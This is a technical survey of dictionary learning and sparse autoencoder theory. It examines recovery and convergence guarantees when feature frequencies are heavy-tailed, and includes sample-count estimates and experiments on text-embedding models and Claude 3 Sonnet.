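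At this step, the 2015 proof divided the largest pair probability by the smallest frequency. The more careful comparison does not require uniform usage, but it still requires frequent atoms to be nearly orthogonal to all other atoms. ODL then reduces the remaining error by subtracting the estimated contributions of the other atoms, and MOD does so by correcting for them through the matrix (X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹.

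### The inverse-cube sample count

With a finite batch, dividing by p_i also magnifies the sampling error. The 2023 theorem needs a new batch in every round, of size approximately

N ≈ log(M)/(p_min³ δ²).

This leaves out constants and a factor of S⁴. In the million-atom example, 1/p_min³ is about 3 × 10¹⁸, compared with 10¹⁵ under uniform usage.

The cube comes from a standard inequality by Bernstein. The probability that an average of N independent terms misses its expected value by more than t is roughly

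exp(−N t²/(2v + r t)),

where v is the variance of one term and r is the largest value it can take. The proof divides each sample's contribution by p_i to rescale the column and, in one step, by another √p_j to weight the errors. This makes r proportional to p_min^(−3/2). The proof then uses r² as an upper limit for v, which gives p_min^(−3).

That limit is very generous, because a contribution reaches its largest size only when a rare atom is active, which almost never happens. Ruetz and Schnass call the count a little too pessimistic and say that estimating the variance directly would lower it. They expect that

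N ≈ log(M)/(p_min^(3/2) δ)

should be enough, which is what Bernstein's inequality gives when the term r t dominates. In the example, 1/p_min^(3/2) is about 1.7 × 10⁹. Under uniform usage they expect an even lower count, of about M log(M)/δ. The table compares these counts with the earlier averaging calculation.

| Samples for an error of 0.1, a million atoms | Uniform usage | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
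| Proved in 2023, per round | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| Expected by Ruetz and Schnass, per round | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Averaging with known supports | 9.0 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁹ |

The proved count is an upper bound on how many samples the algorithms need. Nobody has measured them needing that many, and there is good reason to think they need far fewer. Schnass's *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning* (2015) showed that related algorithms succeed with a sample count proportional to M log(M)/ε², where ε is the error, even when the samples are noisy. For an error of 0.1, this is about 1.4 × 10⁹ samples, a billionth of what the 2023 formula gives under uniform usage.

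A rough calculation for ODL suggests the same. When the supports are correct, the algorithm estimates a_i by subtracting its current estimates of the other nine active atoms from each sample that contains a_i. If every atom has an error of D, the subtraction leaves a remainder with a typical length of 3D. Averaging over n firings with random signs reduces this to 3D/√n, so 36 firings are enough to halve the error. The rarest atom fires that often in about 52 million tokens. This calculation ignores samples in which thresholding picks the wrong support, which are much of what the proof has to control. But it suggests that ODL could need fewer samples than plain averaging, whose error also includes the full contributions of the other atoms.

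An analyst therefore cannot use the published theorem to determine whether 8 billion tokens are enough. The theorem does show that unequal frequencies do not prevent convergence, and that a finite number of samples suffices no matter how rare the rarest atom is.

### Where language models break the assumptions

Rare atoms satisfy the assumptions because the theorem sets no lower limit on p_i other than zero, but common atoms can exceed its upper limit of 1/6. In the million-atom example, the four most common atoms do, with frequencies of 0.695, 0.348, 0.232 and 0.174. Real models also have signals that are active often, such as the dense latents in GPT-2 small.

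The limit of 1/6 mainly keeps p_i close to q_i, so a better proof might relax it. The condition on the weighted dictionary is harder to avoid. It requires

‖AW‖² ≤ γ²/(16 C² L),

up to a factor close to 1. With coefficients of ±1, the left side is the largest variance of the data in any direction. It is at least as large as the frequency of the most common atom, which by itself produces that much variance along a₁. Even if the right side were simply 1/ln M, or 0.072, each of the nine most common atoms would violate the condition.

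With the constants from the proof, no realistic dictionary satisfies the condition. In the example L is about 54, so C = 42 gives a limit of 6.6 × 10⁻⁷, slightly below the frequency of the rarest atom. Using all atoms equally often doesn't satisfy the condition either. Ten active atoms spread over d dimensions produce a variance of at least 10/d in some direction, so d would have to be about 15 million. The permitted starting distance would be 0.0004 instead of 0.07. These figures are pessimistic, since C may be smaller than 42, but they mean that the theorem is useful for showing how its conditions scale, not for testing a particular model.

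An analyst could first remove the nine common atoms, a₁, …, a₉, by projecting every sample onto the space orthogonal to them, which barely shortens the other atoms. Sun and colleagues did something similar with the subspace of dense latents. The 2023 theorem does not cover this, because the number of remaining active atoms varies from sample to sample and any error in estimating the nine directions leaves a residue that acts as noise.

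The theorem also assumes that S atoms explain each sample exactly, without noise, whereas autoencoders such as those of Koriagin and colleagues leave part of the variance unexplained. Moderate noise probably affects accuracy more than it affects the basic mechanism, since Schnass's 2015 result allows such noise for similar algorithms.

The random signs seem less essential. Most sparse autoencoders have positive coefficients, so the average products of different coefficients are not zero and the calculation above does not hold. But if Â is already correct and thresholding finds every support, both updates return A whatever the signs are, as long as X̂X̂ᵀ is invertible. The algorithms may therefore still work with positive coefficients, even though the proof does not cover them.

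Differences in strength are more serious. The theorem assumes that all atoms' coefficients share one distribution of sizes, with a minimum above zero. If the weakest coefficient is a tenth of the strongest, then γ is 0.1, the permitted starting distance shrinks by a factor of 10, and the number of samples required for the guarantee grows by a factor of 10,000. Thresholding also tends to miss a weak atom when stronger ones cause interference of similar size. Rare features in language models could be systematically stronger or weaker than common ones, which would violate the theorem's assumptions.

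Rejective sampling also leaves out groups of atoms that tend to occur together. The proof relies on p_ij never exceeding p_i p_j, but an atom for Python code and one for a particular Python library would fire together far more often than independent atoms would. If i is the rare library atom and j is the Python atom, p_ij/p_i could be close to 1 even if the Python atom appears on only 1% of tokens. The interference from the Python atom would then be up to 100 times as large as the theorem assumes. Ruetz and Schnass list such pairs as a subject for future work and give neighbouring wavelets in images as an example.

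The fresh-sample requirement is easier to meet. Each batch must be independent of the current dictionary. This is true if training never reuses a token and documents in different batches are unrelated. Replaying stored activations, as Koriagin and colleagues recommend, breaks this independence.

### The starting dictionary and later work

The theorem gives no method for finding a good starting dictionary. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.08 with the closest of a million random atoms, and its cosine with the second closest is almost as large. The second way to qualify requires a column's cosine with its own atom to be about 14 times its cosine with any other atom, even ignoring constants. Ruetz and Schnass acknowledge that a random start is unlikely to meet the condition. They also note that one can construct well-behaved starting dictionaries from which both algorithms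 converge to a wrong solution.

They expected a partial result to be possible, in which most atoms converge even if some columns start badly. Such a result would suit language models better than an all-or-nothing theorem. It would also support the methods for replacing bad columns and choosing the number of atoms during training in *Dictionary learning – from local towards global and adaptive* (Pali and Schnass, 2018). In that paper's synthetic experiments, the resulting algorithm recovered the dictionary without being given its size or S, even with noise and outliers. It also learned sensible dictionaries from images, for which Pali and Schnass think it unlikely that all atoms are used equally often.

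The group's publication list at the University of Innsbruck runs to 2025. It still has the 2023 paper under preprints and includes no later paper on partial convergence, noise or starting dictionaries for unequal frequencies. The closest follow-up is a 2023 master's thesis by Kühmeier, which, judging by its title, analyses convergence with unequal supports and unequal coefficient sizes.

*Iterative Atom Refinement* (Christie, Moscoso and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for random starts, but only when all atoms are used equally often. The method starts from a random direction, selects the N/M samples with the largest inner products with it, and averages them to get a new direction. The paper proves that three such rounds identify an atom with high probability if the atoms are orthogonal, all nonzero coefficients equal 1, and every possible support occurs exactly once. About M log M independent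 starts then recover the whole dictionary.

The proof uses equal frequencies to show that if the current direction is closer to atom 1 than to atom 2, the selection contains atom 1 at least as often as atom 2. Replacing atom 2 with atom 1 in any selected sample gives another sample with at least as large an inner product, and that sample is also in the data because every support occurs exactly once. With unequal frequencies, the two samples are no longer equally common, so the selection can contain a frequent atom more often than a rare one even if the starting direction was closer to the rare one. The selection can also be larger than the number of samples that contain a rare atom. In the million-atom example, the rarest atom appears in only about 0.7 N/M samples, so at least 30% of any selection would not contain it.

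## Guarantees for arbitrary supports

The alternating-minimisation theorem allows very unequal frequencies but assumes that atoms fire almost independently. Features in text, such as those for Python code and a Python library, often don't. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan make no assumption about which atoms occur together in most of the data, but they require a small part of the data to use all atoms about equally.

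### The semirandom model

Their semirandom model generates N samples as follows:

1. A share β of the samples gets random supports. Each atom is active with probability about S/M, and knowing that a few other atoms are active raises this by at most a constant factor.
2. An adversary looks at these supports and picks the rest in any way, with at most S atoms in each.
3. Every active coefficient gets an independent random value, symmetric around zero, with a size between 1 and a constant C.
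4. A shuffle hides which samples have random supports.

The adversary's samples can ruin a method that averages over the whole data set, even though they are valid combinations of the same atoms and so in principle only add information. If the adversary keeps activating the same ten atoms together, the matrix Q in the 2015 algorithm of Arora and colleagues can have a top singular vector along the sum of the ten, which is not close to any of them.

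Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan give a polynomial-time algorithm that needs no starting dictionary and recovers every atom to within any chosen ε, with probability at least 1 − 1/M. The number of samples is polynomial in d, M, S, 1/ε and 1/β. The atoms must be incoherent, and S can be as large as about √d if M is not much larger than d. A smaller β increases the number of samples but does not affect the limit on S or the accuracy.

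The figure of about √d omits very large factors. The theorem divides √d by, among other things, the sixteenth power of a number no smaller than (M/d) ln²(dM). With a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, that power is at least about 10⁸¹. The theorem is therefore informative about which supports an efficient algorithm can handle, but it gives no guarantee for dictionaries of realistic size.

### Proposing candidate directions

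The algorithm picks at least 15 samples u₁, …, u₁₅ and computes a weighted average of the data,

v = average of ⟨y, u₁⟩⟨y, u₂⟩ ⋯ ⟨y, u₁₅⟩ y.

Suppose all coefficients are ±1 and the 15 samples share only atom i, with the same sign. If y contains atom i, each inner product is close to y's coefficient x_i. The weight is then about x_i¹⁵ = x_i, so y contributes a_i plus other atoms with random signs. If y does not contain atom i, the weight is tiny. With S = 10 and d = 4,096, two samples with no atom in common typically have an inner product of about 0.16, and 15 such factors multiply to about 10⁻¹². The 2015 algorithm uses only two factors, so it suppresses interference far less.

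The analyst doesn't know which samples share a single atom, so the algorithm tries many sets and uses a test to discard the failures. This takes polynomial time but is far from practical, because twenty million samples contain about 10⁹⁷ sets of 15.

The proof bounds the error in v relative to the frequency of the most common atom, so it guarantees recovery in one pass only for atoms within a factor of log M of that frequency. In the million-atom example with α = 1, these are the 13 most common atoms. A linear program then uses the atoms found so far to reweight the samples so that an undiscovered atom becomes the most common.

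The crudest way to reweight is to drop every sample that contains a known atom. If atoms fire independently, 5.7% of samples contain none of the first 13. Atom 14 is the most common atom in those samples, and a second pass on them recovers atoms up to rank 193. About six passes would recover all million atoms, but the last would use only 4 in 100,000 of the original samples. The rarest atom is no more common in those remaining samples than in the full data, so this approach would need about 27,000 times as many samples, though better weights should waste fewer.

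### Testing a candidate by its histogram

The test takes a unit vector z and computes |⟨z, y⟩| for every sample y. If z is an atom and the coefficients are ±1, the values are close to 1 when the atom is active and close to 0 when it is not. With ten active atoms in 4,096 dimensions, interference typically shifts them by about 0.05. The test accepts z if almost no values fall between the two clusters and enough fall in the upper one. The required number is proportional to how often the rarest atom appears, so the test does not reject an atom just because it is rare. The algorithm then refines z by averaging the samples whose inner product with z is at least 1/2.

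The harder part of the proof is showing that wrong vectors fail. One kind of wrong vector z has small inner products with many atoms, and these occasionally add up to 1. Because signs are random, flipping the signs of a random third of the terms gives an equally likely sample whose inner product with z is about 1/3. So if z has inner products near 1 with some samples, it also has plenty of inner products in the gap.

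Another kind of wrong candidate z has a large inner product with one atom, say 0.6. A sample that contains this atom, and no other atom with a large inner product, gives a value near 0.6, so the test rejects z. The test therefore needs, for every atom i and every small set T of other atoms, enough samples in which i is active and no atom in T is. The random part of the data provides these samples.

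Any data with such samples suffice, whether or not the data have a random part. The test also works for S proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. Running it on a fine grid of all directions would identify every atom from polynomially many samples, but could take exponential time.

### The triples condition

When all coefficients are ±1, the supports can instead satisfy the condition that every three atoms occur together in at least a fraction q of the samples. A number of samples polynomial in d, M, S, 1/ε and 1/q then determines the dictionary. The atoms must again be nearly orthogonal in small groups, and the method again tests a grid of directions. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can do the same when S is almost proportional to d.

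The condition deals with vectors whose inner products with several atoms are close to 1/2. A unit vector can have at most four such atoms. If two are active, their contributions add up to 0 or ±1, the same values a true atom gives. If three are active, they add up to ±1/2 or ±3/2, and the vector fails the test.

A vector with only two such atoms needs a further check, which is to average the samples whose inner product with it is close to 1. This average is the sum of the two atoms (up to signs), with length about 1.41, whereas the average for a true atom has length 1.

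### Four atoms that pairs cannot identify

Pairs are not enough in general. Let a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ be four atoms at right angles, and define

b₁ = ½(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄), b₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄),

b₃ = ½(a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄), b₄ = ½(a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄).

These are also unit vectors at right angles, and each makes an angle of 60 degrees with the nearest direction (a_i or −a_i) in the original dictionary. Suppose every sample contains exactly two of the four atoms, with coefficients ±1, and all six pairs are equally likely. Then every sample is also a combination of exactly two of the b's:

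a₁ + a₂ = b₁ + b₂, a₁ − a₂ = b₃ + b₄,

a₁ + a₃ = b₁ + b₄, a₁ − a₃ = b₂ + b₃,

and so on for the other pairs. Both dictionaries produce the same 24 vectors with the same probabilities, so no method can tell them apart from any number of samples. The atoms are all equally common, each active in half of the samples, so rarity plays no part in the failure. By putting many such blocks into one dictionary, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan obtain a number of indistinguishable dictionaries that grows exponentially with S.

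However, small changes to the data remove the ambiguity. The sample a₁ + a₂ + a₃ would need all four b's, with coefficients of 3/2 and ±1/2, so one such sample rules out the alternative dictionary. So does a sample that contains only a₁, or one with coefficients of different sizes, such as 2a₁ + a₂. Unequal frequencies can also rule it out if the analyst can assume independent random signs. If a₁ and a₂ occur together more often than a₃ and a₄, then b₁ and b₂ have the same sign more often than opposite signs, which contradicts the assumption.

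The triples condition is therefore sufficient, but Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan don't show that it is necessary, and in some cases it isn't. For example, if each sample contains only one atom, no triple occurs, but the atoms can still be recovered because each sample points along its atom.

### Applying the conditions to a heavy tail

The random part of the data activates every atom with probability about S/M, so the overall frequencies must satisfy

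p_i ≥ βS/M for every i, approximately.

In the million-atom example, the rarest atom's frequency is 0.07 times S/M, so β can be at most 0.07. At that limit, the adversary never uses the rarest atom.

If the atoms fire independently, β must be much smaller, at most about 0.0006. Only about 6 in 10,000 samples contain none of the 10,000 most common atoms, but at least 90% of the random supports would contain none of them, because each atom appears in only 1 in 100,000 random supports. The guarantee still applies to any data with such a random part, but the number of samples needed depends on a power of 1/β that the theorem does not specify.

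The triples condition is harder to meet. If atoms occur independently, the three rarest occur together with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, or once in 3 × 10¹⁸ tokens. Three atoms near rank 1,400 would be expected to occur together only once in 8 billion tokens.

Uniform usage would not solve this. A million atoms form 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples, and a support of ten atoms contains only 120 of them, so covering every triple takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁵ samples however the supports are chosen. Some triples also cannot occur because their features exclude each other, as when one atom means that the current token is "the" and another that it is "of".

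The condition with a set T of inactive atoms suits a heavy tail much better. If T consists of the 1,000 most common atoms, the rarest atom appears without any of them in about 2 in a billion samples, which is still billions of times more frequent than the rarest triple. The condition also allows coefficients of different sizes. However, it fails for nested features, such as when the library atom never fires without the Python atom.

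### Which result came first

Ruetz and Schnass claimed in 2023 to have the first result beyond nearly uniform supports. If that claim covers all recovery theorems, it is too broad, because the 2018 algorithm already handles data whose overall support distribution is far from uniform.

The claim is easier to defend for convergence theorems about widely used algorithms. Ruetz and Schnass do not need a part of the data with nearly uniform supports, as the 2018 algorithm does. Some identifiability results also drop this requirement, but recovering the dictionary through them may take exponential time.

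### Uniqueness without a probability model

Older results give conditions under which a set of samples can have only one sparse explanation, without assuming any distribution of supports. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume the spark condition, meaning that no two different coefficient vectors with at most S nonzero entries produce the same sample. They prove that, under this condition, enough samples from every possible support determine the dictionary and the coefficients up to order and scale.

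The proof works by counting supports. There are C(M, S) ways to choose S atoms from M, so if one true support has S × C(M, S) samples, any alternative dictionary must represent at least S of them with a single support of its own. When the coefficients are in general position, those S samples span the whole space of the true support, so the two supports span the same space. Intersecting the spaces of different supports then isolates the atoms. For example, the plane through a₁ and a₂ meets the plane through a₁ and a₃ in the line along a₁.

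This argument does not contradict the four-atom example, even though all pairs occur there. With coefficients of ±1, each plane contains samples along only two lines, which is too few for the counting step. Language-model features vary in strength, so that ambiguity may matter less for them.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that far fewer supports suffice if the supports containing any given atom have only that atom in common and every atom belongs to the same number r of supports. For example, if 100 atoms form a 10 × 10 grid, the 10 rows and 10 columns suffice, with r = 2. Some supports can occur much more often than others, so the atoms' frequencies can still differ. The result also holds under noise, with an error proportional to the noise level.

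It also covers a dictionary with too many latents. If m exceeds M only slightly, it still guarantees recovery of at least M − (r − 1)(m − M) atoms. In the grid, five extra latents would leave at most five atoms unrecovered.

The number of samples per support remains enormous, as the million-atom example shows.

| Result | Supports that must occur | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, constructed coefficients | every set of 10 atoms | 8 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
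| Hillar and Sommer, random coefficients | every set of 10 atoms | 3 × 10⁵⁴ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, atoms arranged in a circle | every 10 neighbours, a million sets in all | 2 × 10⁶⁰ |

These sample counts are upper bounds on the number needed, and they are probably very loose. In simulations with few supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that recovery became almost certain at a small fraction of their theoretical count. The number of samples necessary is an open question.

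Far fewer samples can suffice without superposition. For M ≤ d, Cohen and Gillis (2018) prove in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that the dictionary is unique given on the order of M³/(M − S)² well-spread samples. With M = 4,096 and S = 10, this is about 4,100 before constants, although there are 4 × 10²⁹ possible supports. They also disprove an earlier published theorem by giving nine samples in three dimensions that fit two different dictionaries. *BLISS* (2026) restates another condition for this setting. The condition divides each atom's coefficients by their total absolute size, so an atom's rarity alone should matter little. Neither result covers a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions.

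Bhaskara and Tai (2019), in *Approximate Guarantees for Dictionary Learning*, assume neither incoherence nor random supports and allow some samples to be outliers. They seek an approximate sparse factorisation of the data, which is a weaker goal than recovering the dictionary.

Peng and colleagues apply the intersection argument to positive coefficients. They assume that all samples have the same number of active atoms and that coefficients vary continuously within each support. If a learned dictionary reconstructs the samples from one support accurately enough, some set of its latents must span nearly the same space as those samples. Intersecting the spaces for different supports then recovers the atoms.

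For a rare atom, it is hard to reach that accuracy on the few samples that contain it. In the million-atom example, the overall squared error alone can guarantee that an autoencoder has not missed the rarest atom only if that error is below about 7 parts in 100 million of the data's average squared length.

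## How many atoms a dictionary of limited size recovers

Most recovery guarantees assume that the number of latents in the dictionary, m, equals or slightly exceeds the number of atoms, M. Nobody knows M for a language model, and it could be larger than the number of latents in any existing autoencoder. A dictionary with fewer latents than atoms cannot recover them all, so we need to ask which ones it recovers.

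Such a dictionary cannot simply reproduce the data in some more economical way. Peng and colleagues consider data in which every set of S atoms can occur, with coefficients that vary freely. They prove that any dictionary with fewer than M latents that reproduces every sample exactly must use at least 2S latents on some samples. If the atoms point in generic directions, the number of active latents on some samples is at least

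1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M.

With a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary of 900,000 latents would need at least 411 active latents on some samples, where the true dictionary needs 10. Below 500,000 latents, no dictionary with uniquely determined coefficients can be exact. A dictionary that is both small and sparse must therefore make errors, and the atoms' frequencies influence where they occur.

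### The recovery principle

The theorem that Peng and colleagues call the *recovery principle* compares dictionaries by their expected squared reconstruction error. It considers dictionaries with m latents that use at most S of them on each sample, with positive coefficients. A dictionary is near-optimal if its error is at most C₀ times the lowest possible error, where C₀ is a fixed number above 1. The tail mass T(m) is the sum of the firing frequencies of all atoms ranked below the m-th. A near-optimal dictionary recovers every atom i that satisfies

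p_i ≥ C T(m).

It recovers both the atom's direction and its activations, to any accuracy short of perfect. Higher accuracy requires a larger constant C, but C does not depend on m or M. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every sample contains exactly S atoms. Their coefficients lie between 0 and 1, and their joint density is bounded above and below.
- Whenever atom i is active, any other given atom is inactive with probability at least ρ.
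- No combination of up to 2S atoms nearly cancels out, and the same holds for the latents.

None of these assumptions restricts how often each atom fires. Unlike under rejective sampling, atoms may also occur together more often than chance, as long as the presence of one atom never guarantees the presence of another. The condition on the latents is more restrictive, since it excludes the nearly opposite pairs that are common among dense latents.

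The theorem does not give the number of samples needed, because its error is an average over the whole distribution. It also gives no algorithm, since it assumes a near-optimal dictionary, which training may not produce. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with nested features, and none recovered the full dictionary. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a latent and its closest atom was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. These runs do not contradict the theorem, which allows only S active latents, but they show that a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that its premises hold.

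### From a small error to individual atoms

The proof links the frequency of an atom to the error of the whole dictionary in three steps:

1. A dictionary that keeps the m most common atoms, with their true coefficients, has an expected error of at most S T(m). A near-optimal dictionary therefore has an error of at most C₀ S T(m).
2. If p_i is much larger than this error, the dictionary must reconstruct most samples that contain atom i accurately. Otherwise those samples alone would push the error above the limit.
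3. The intersection argument described earlier then applies. For every other atom j, at least one accurately reconstructed support contains i and omits j, so the matching sets of latents have a single latent in common.

That latent points nearly along a_i. It also belongs to the matching set exactly when atom i is active, which gives activation recovery.

The difficult part is showing that each support has one matching set of latents. The dictionary could cover the space of one support in many small patches, each with its own set of latents, and the number of possible sets grows with m. The proof starts with a ball of points in that space and a latent that has a sizeable coefficient at one of them. Since small groups of latents cannot nearly cancel, coefficients change only gradually between points, so this latent stays active throughout a smaller ball. Repeating this step S times gives a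 ball where the same S latents are active everywhere. The proof doesn't require counting the possible sets, so C is independent of m.

The repetitions make the constant C very large, however. Each one shrinks the ball by a factor of at least 16S, and C depends on a high power of this shrinkage. For S = 10, the proof's value of C exceeds 10³⁰⁰. Peng and colleagues provide a computer-checked proof, so the theorem is correct, but only the form of its condition can be informative about real dictionaries.

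### The length of the guaranteed prefix

Since the condition depends only on frequency, the atoms it covers are always the most common ones, a prefix of the frequency ranking. Suppose p_i is proportional to i^(−α) with α above 1, and the dictionary is very large. The sum over the tail is then close to an integral, and

T(m)/p₁ ≈ m^(1−α)/(α − 1).

Putting this into the condition and solving for i gives

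i ≤ ((α − 1)/C)^(1/α) m^(1−1/α).

The guaranteed prefix therefore grows like m^(1−1/α), so it becomes a smaller fraction of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. The table shows this power for two dictionary sizes. It also shows the full formula with C set to 1, which is far below the value in the proof.

| α | m^(1−1/α), m = 131,072 | Full formula with C = 1, m = 131,072 | m^(1−1/α), m = 33.6 million |
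|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 | 1 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 51 | 32 | 322 |
| 2 | 362 | 362 | 5,793 |

At α = 1 the tail is even heavier. In the million-atom example, the atoms beyond rank 131,072 have a combined frequency of 1.41, about twice that of the most common atom (0.695), so the theorem covers no atoms unless C is below about 0.49. Even with C = 1, a dictionary would need about 368,000 latents for the condition to cover the most common atom. With the constant from the proof, the condition holds only when T(m) is zero, so the dictionary must have a latent for every atom.

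A better proof could lower C but could not remove the comparison with T(m), as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the atoms are nearly orthogonal and equally strong, and the best dictionary keeps the m most common ones. Replacing atom i with atom m + 1 raises the error by roughly p_i − p_(m+1), relative to a total of T(m). In the million-atom example, dropping the most common atom makes the error only about 1.5 times as large, and a dictionary within 1% of the lowest error could still lack the 50th most common atom. The same limit applies to any guarantee that covers all dictionaries within a constant factor of the optimum. Peng and colleagues likewise suspect that a stronger theorem would have to use the structure of optimal dictionaries.

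Uniform usage is the worst case for this condition. If all atoms are equally common, T(m) is (M − m) times the frequency of each atom, so the condition fails as soon as more than 1/C atoms lack a latent. A dictionary that is too small then does equally well whichever atoms it leaves out. Unequal frequencies make it harder to recover every atom, but they make it possible to predict which atoms a small dictionary will recover.

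### Simulated dictionaries recover far more

In simulations with known atoms, Peng and colleagues found that autoencoders recover a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees. They placed 4,096 randomly oriented atoms in 512 dimensions, with S = 8 and coefficients spread evenly between 0 and 1. They chose the supports by rejective sampling, with weights proportional to i^(−α) and α set to 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 or 2.4. The theorem gives no guarantee when α is 0.8. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents on 1.02 billion samples each, using three random seeds per setting.

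An atom counted as recovered in direction if its cosine with a latent was at least 0.9, and in activation if the F1 score was at least 0.8. The recovered prefix was the longest run of top-ranked atoms of which at least 90% met the criterion. Allowing some misses is sensible because a single miss near the top would otherwise end the prefix.

The simulations also tested whether latents persist, meaning that they have a match in every larger dictionary. At α = 1.6, with the correct number of active latents, between 93.6% and 96.1% of latents had persistent activations, depending on dictionary size. In a dictionary of 2,048 latents, that is more than 1,900, compared with a value of 17 for m^(1−1/α). These matches are between learned dictionaries, so they are not a direct count of recovered atoms, but they are hard to reconcile with only a few dozen latents being stable.

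A shortage of samples had little effect in these experiments. By a rough calculation, the rarest atom appeared about 16,000 times during training at α = 1.6 and about 180 times at α = 2.4. The data were favourable in other ways too. They had no noise, a known S and only eight atoms per dimension, compared with 244 for a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions.

Knowing S matters when setting the number of latents an autoencoder can use per sample. In a further set of runs at α = 1.6, this limit ranged from 1 to 32, while every sample contained eight atoms. Some error was tolerable, but a limit far below eight especially reduced the persistence of activations. A latent can keep its direction from one dictionary to the next and still fire on different samples.

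### Tests on two text-embedding models

If real representations consist of atoms, the recovery principle predicts that larger dictionaries keep the latents of smaller ones, and that dictionaries trained on different datasets share the atoms common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so frequencies here are shares of texts, not tokens. They used about 90 million embeddings from 13 collections of questions, answers and passages.

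For each model, TopK autoencoders were trained with 512 to 131,072 latents, and their decoder directions were matched one to one, counting only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows how many directions had a match in every larger dictionary.

| Latents | Gemini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

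Such matches do not arise by chance, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a very loose standard for claiming that two latents represent the same atom. Matching latents by their activations instead gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron at 4,096 latents. The lower persistence at 32,768 latents is less surprising given that two Gemini dictionaries of that size that differ only in their random seed share just 54% of their directions.

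Dictionaries with 16,384 latents were trained on five data mixtures, including one built from Wikipedia-based collections and one that excluded them. Pairs of these dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Similar variance in the two mixtures therefore does not fully explain the overlap between autoencoders.

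More frequent latents are also more stable, as the principle predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of comparisons. For matches across training data, the range is 84% to 93%, with a latent's frequency taken as the lower of its frequencies in the two mixtures. The association is weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

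This is good evidence that frequency affects what a dictionary learns reliably, but it does not prove that atoms exist. A rare latent receives fewer training updates, so its direction would probably be noisier even if the data contained no atoms. Clustered data without atoms could also produce persistent directions, because dictionaries of every size would have latents for the largest clusters. Peng and colleagues compared their autoencoders with k-means, a standard clustering method. As the number of clusters grows, the large clusters disappear, whereas larger autoencoders keep about as many frequent latents as smaller ones and add rarer ones. This is evidence against the simplest clustering explanation, although the limits on the number of active latents partly determine the shape of these curves.

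Comparing dictionaries across the two embedding models avoids the problem of a shared vector space. Of the 131,072 latents in each of the largest dictionaries, about 11,000 have a partner in the other model with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. Some of these shared features are fairly specific, such as mechanical bearings and species of milkvetch. The tests do not cover activations inside a language model at individual tokens, which Peng and colleagues call a natural next step.

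### Nested features in small and large dictionaries

The recovery principle excludes nested features, such as the Python library atom in the earlier example. A second theorem by Peng and colleagues covers a simple case of nesting. The atoms form families of one parent and two children, and whenever a family is active, the parent and exactly one child fire. If p_i is now the frequency of family i and T(n) is the total frequency of the families ranked below n, a near-optimal dictionary recovers the activations of all three atoms when

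p_i ≥ C T(m/3),

with m/3 rounded down. It does not necessarily recover their directions. If z_p and z_c are the coefficients of a parent and its child, then for any λ ≥ 0,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p).

Both sides use two latents that fire on exactly the same samples, but the child's direction differs between the two sides. An analyst who tests only directions could therefore conclude that a dictionary missed a child atom even though it recovered that atom's activations.

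Smaller dictionaries often merge the atoms of a family instead of dropping the rarest. For example, a family might have a parent atom for pets and child atoms for cats and dogs. With one latent for the family, the best choice is a blend of all three atoms, which fires on every pet. With two, it is one latent for "pet plus cat" and one for "pet plus dog". These two reconstruct the data perfectly if parent and child are equally strong, but neither fires on all pets. A third latent allows the dictionary to separate the parent from the children.

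The Gemini dictionaries follow this pattern for words that begin with "a". In each dictionary, Peng and colleagues chose the latent that best detects these words and measured its recall on words with particular second letters.

| Latents | Recall on "ab" | Recall on "ah" | Recall on "ap" | Recall on "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
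| 131,072 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents have taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words, and each of their directions contains part of the direction for "a". The parent, "a", returns in the largest dictionary, but the dip also disappears when the smaller dictionaries are allowed as many active latents per sample as the largest one. The problem at 2,048 latents may therefore come more from the limit on active latents than from the dictionary's size, and adding latents without raising that limit might not bring the parent back.

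### Concept frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

The idea that larger dictionaries reach rarer features is older than the theorem. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They then looked for latents that stood for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, checking 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

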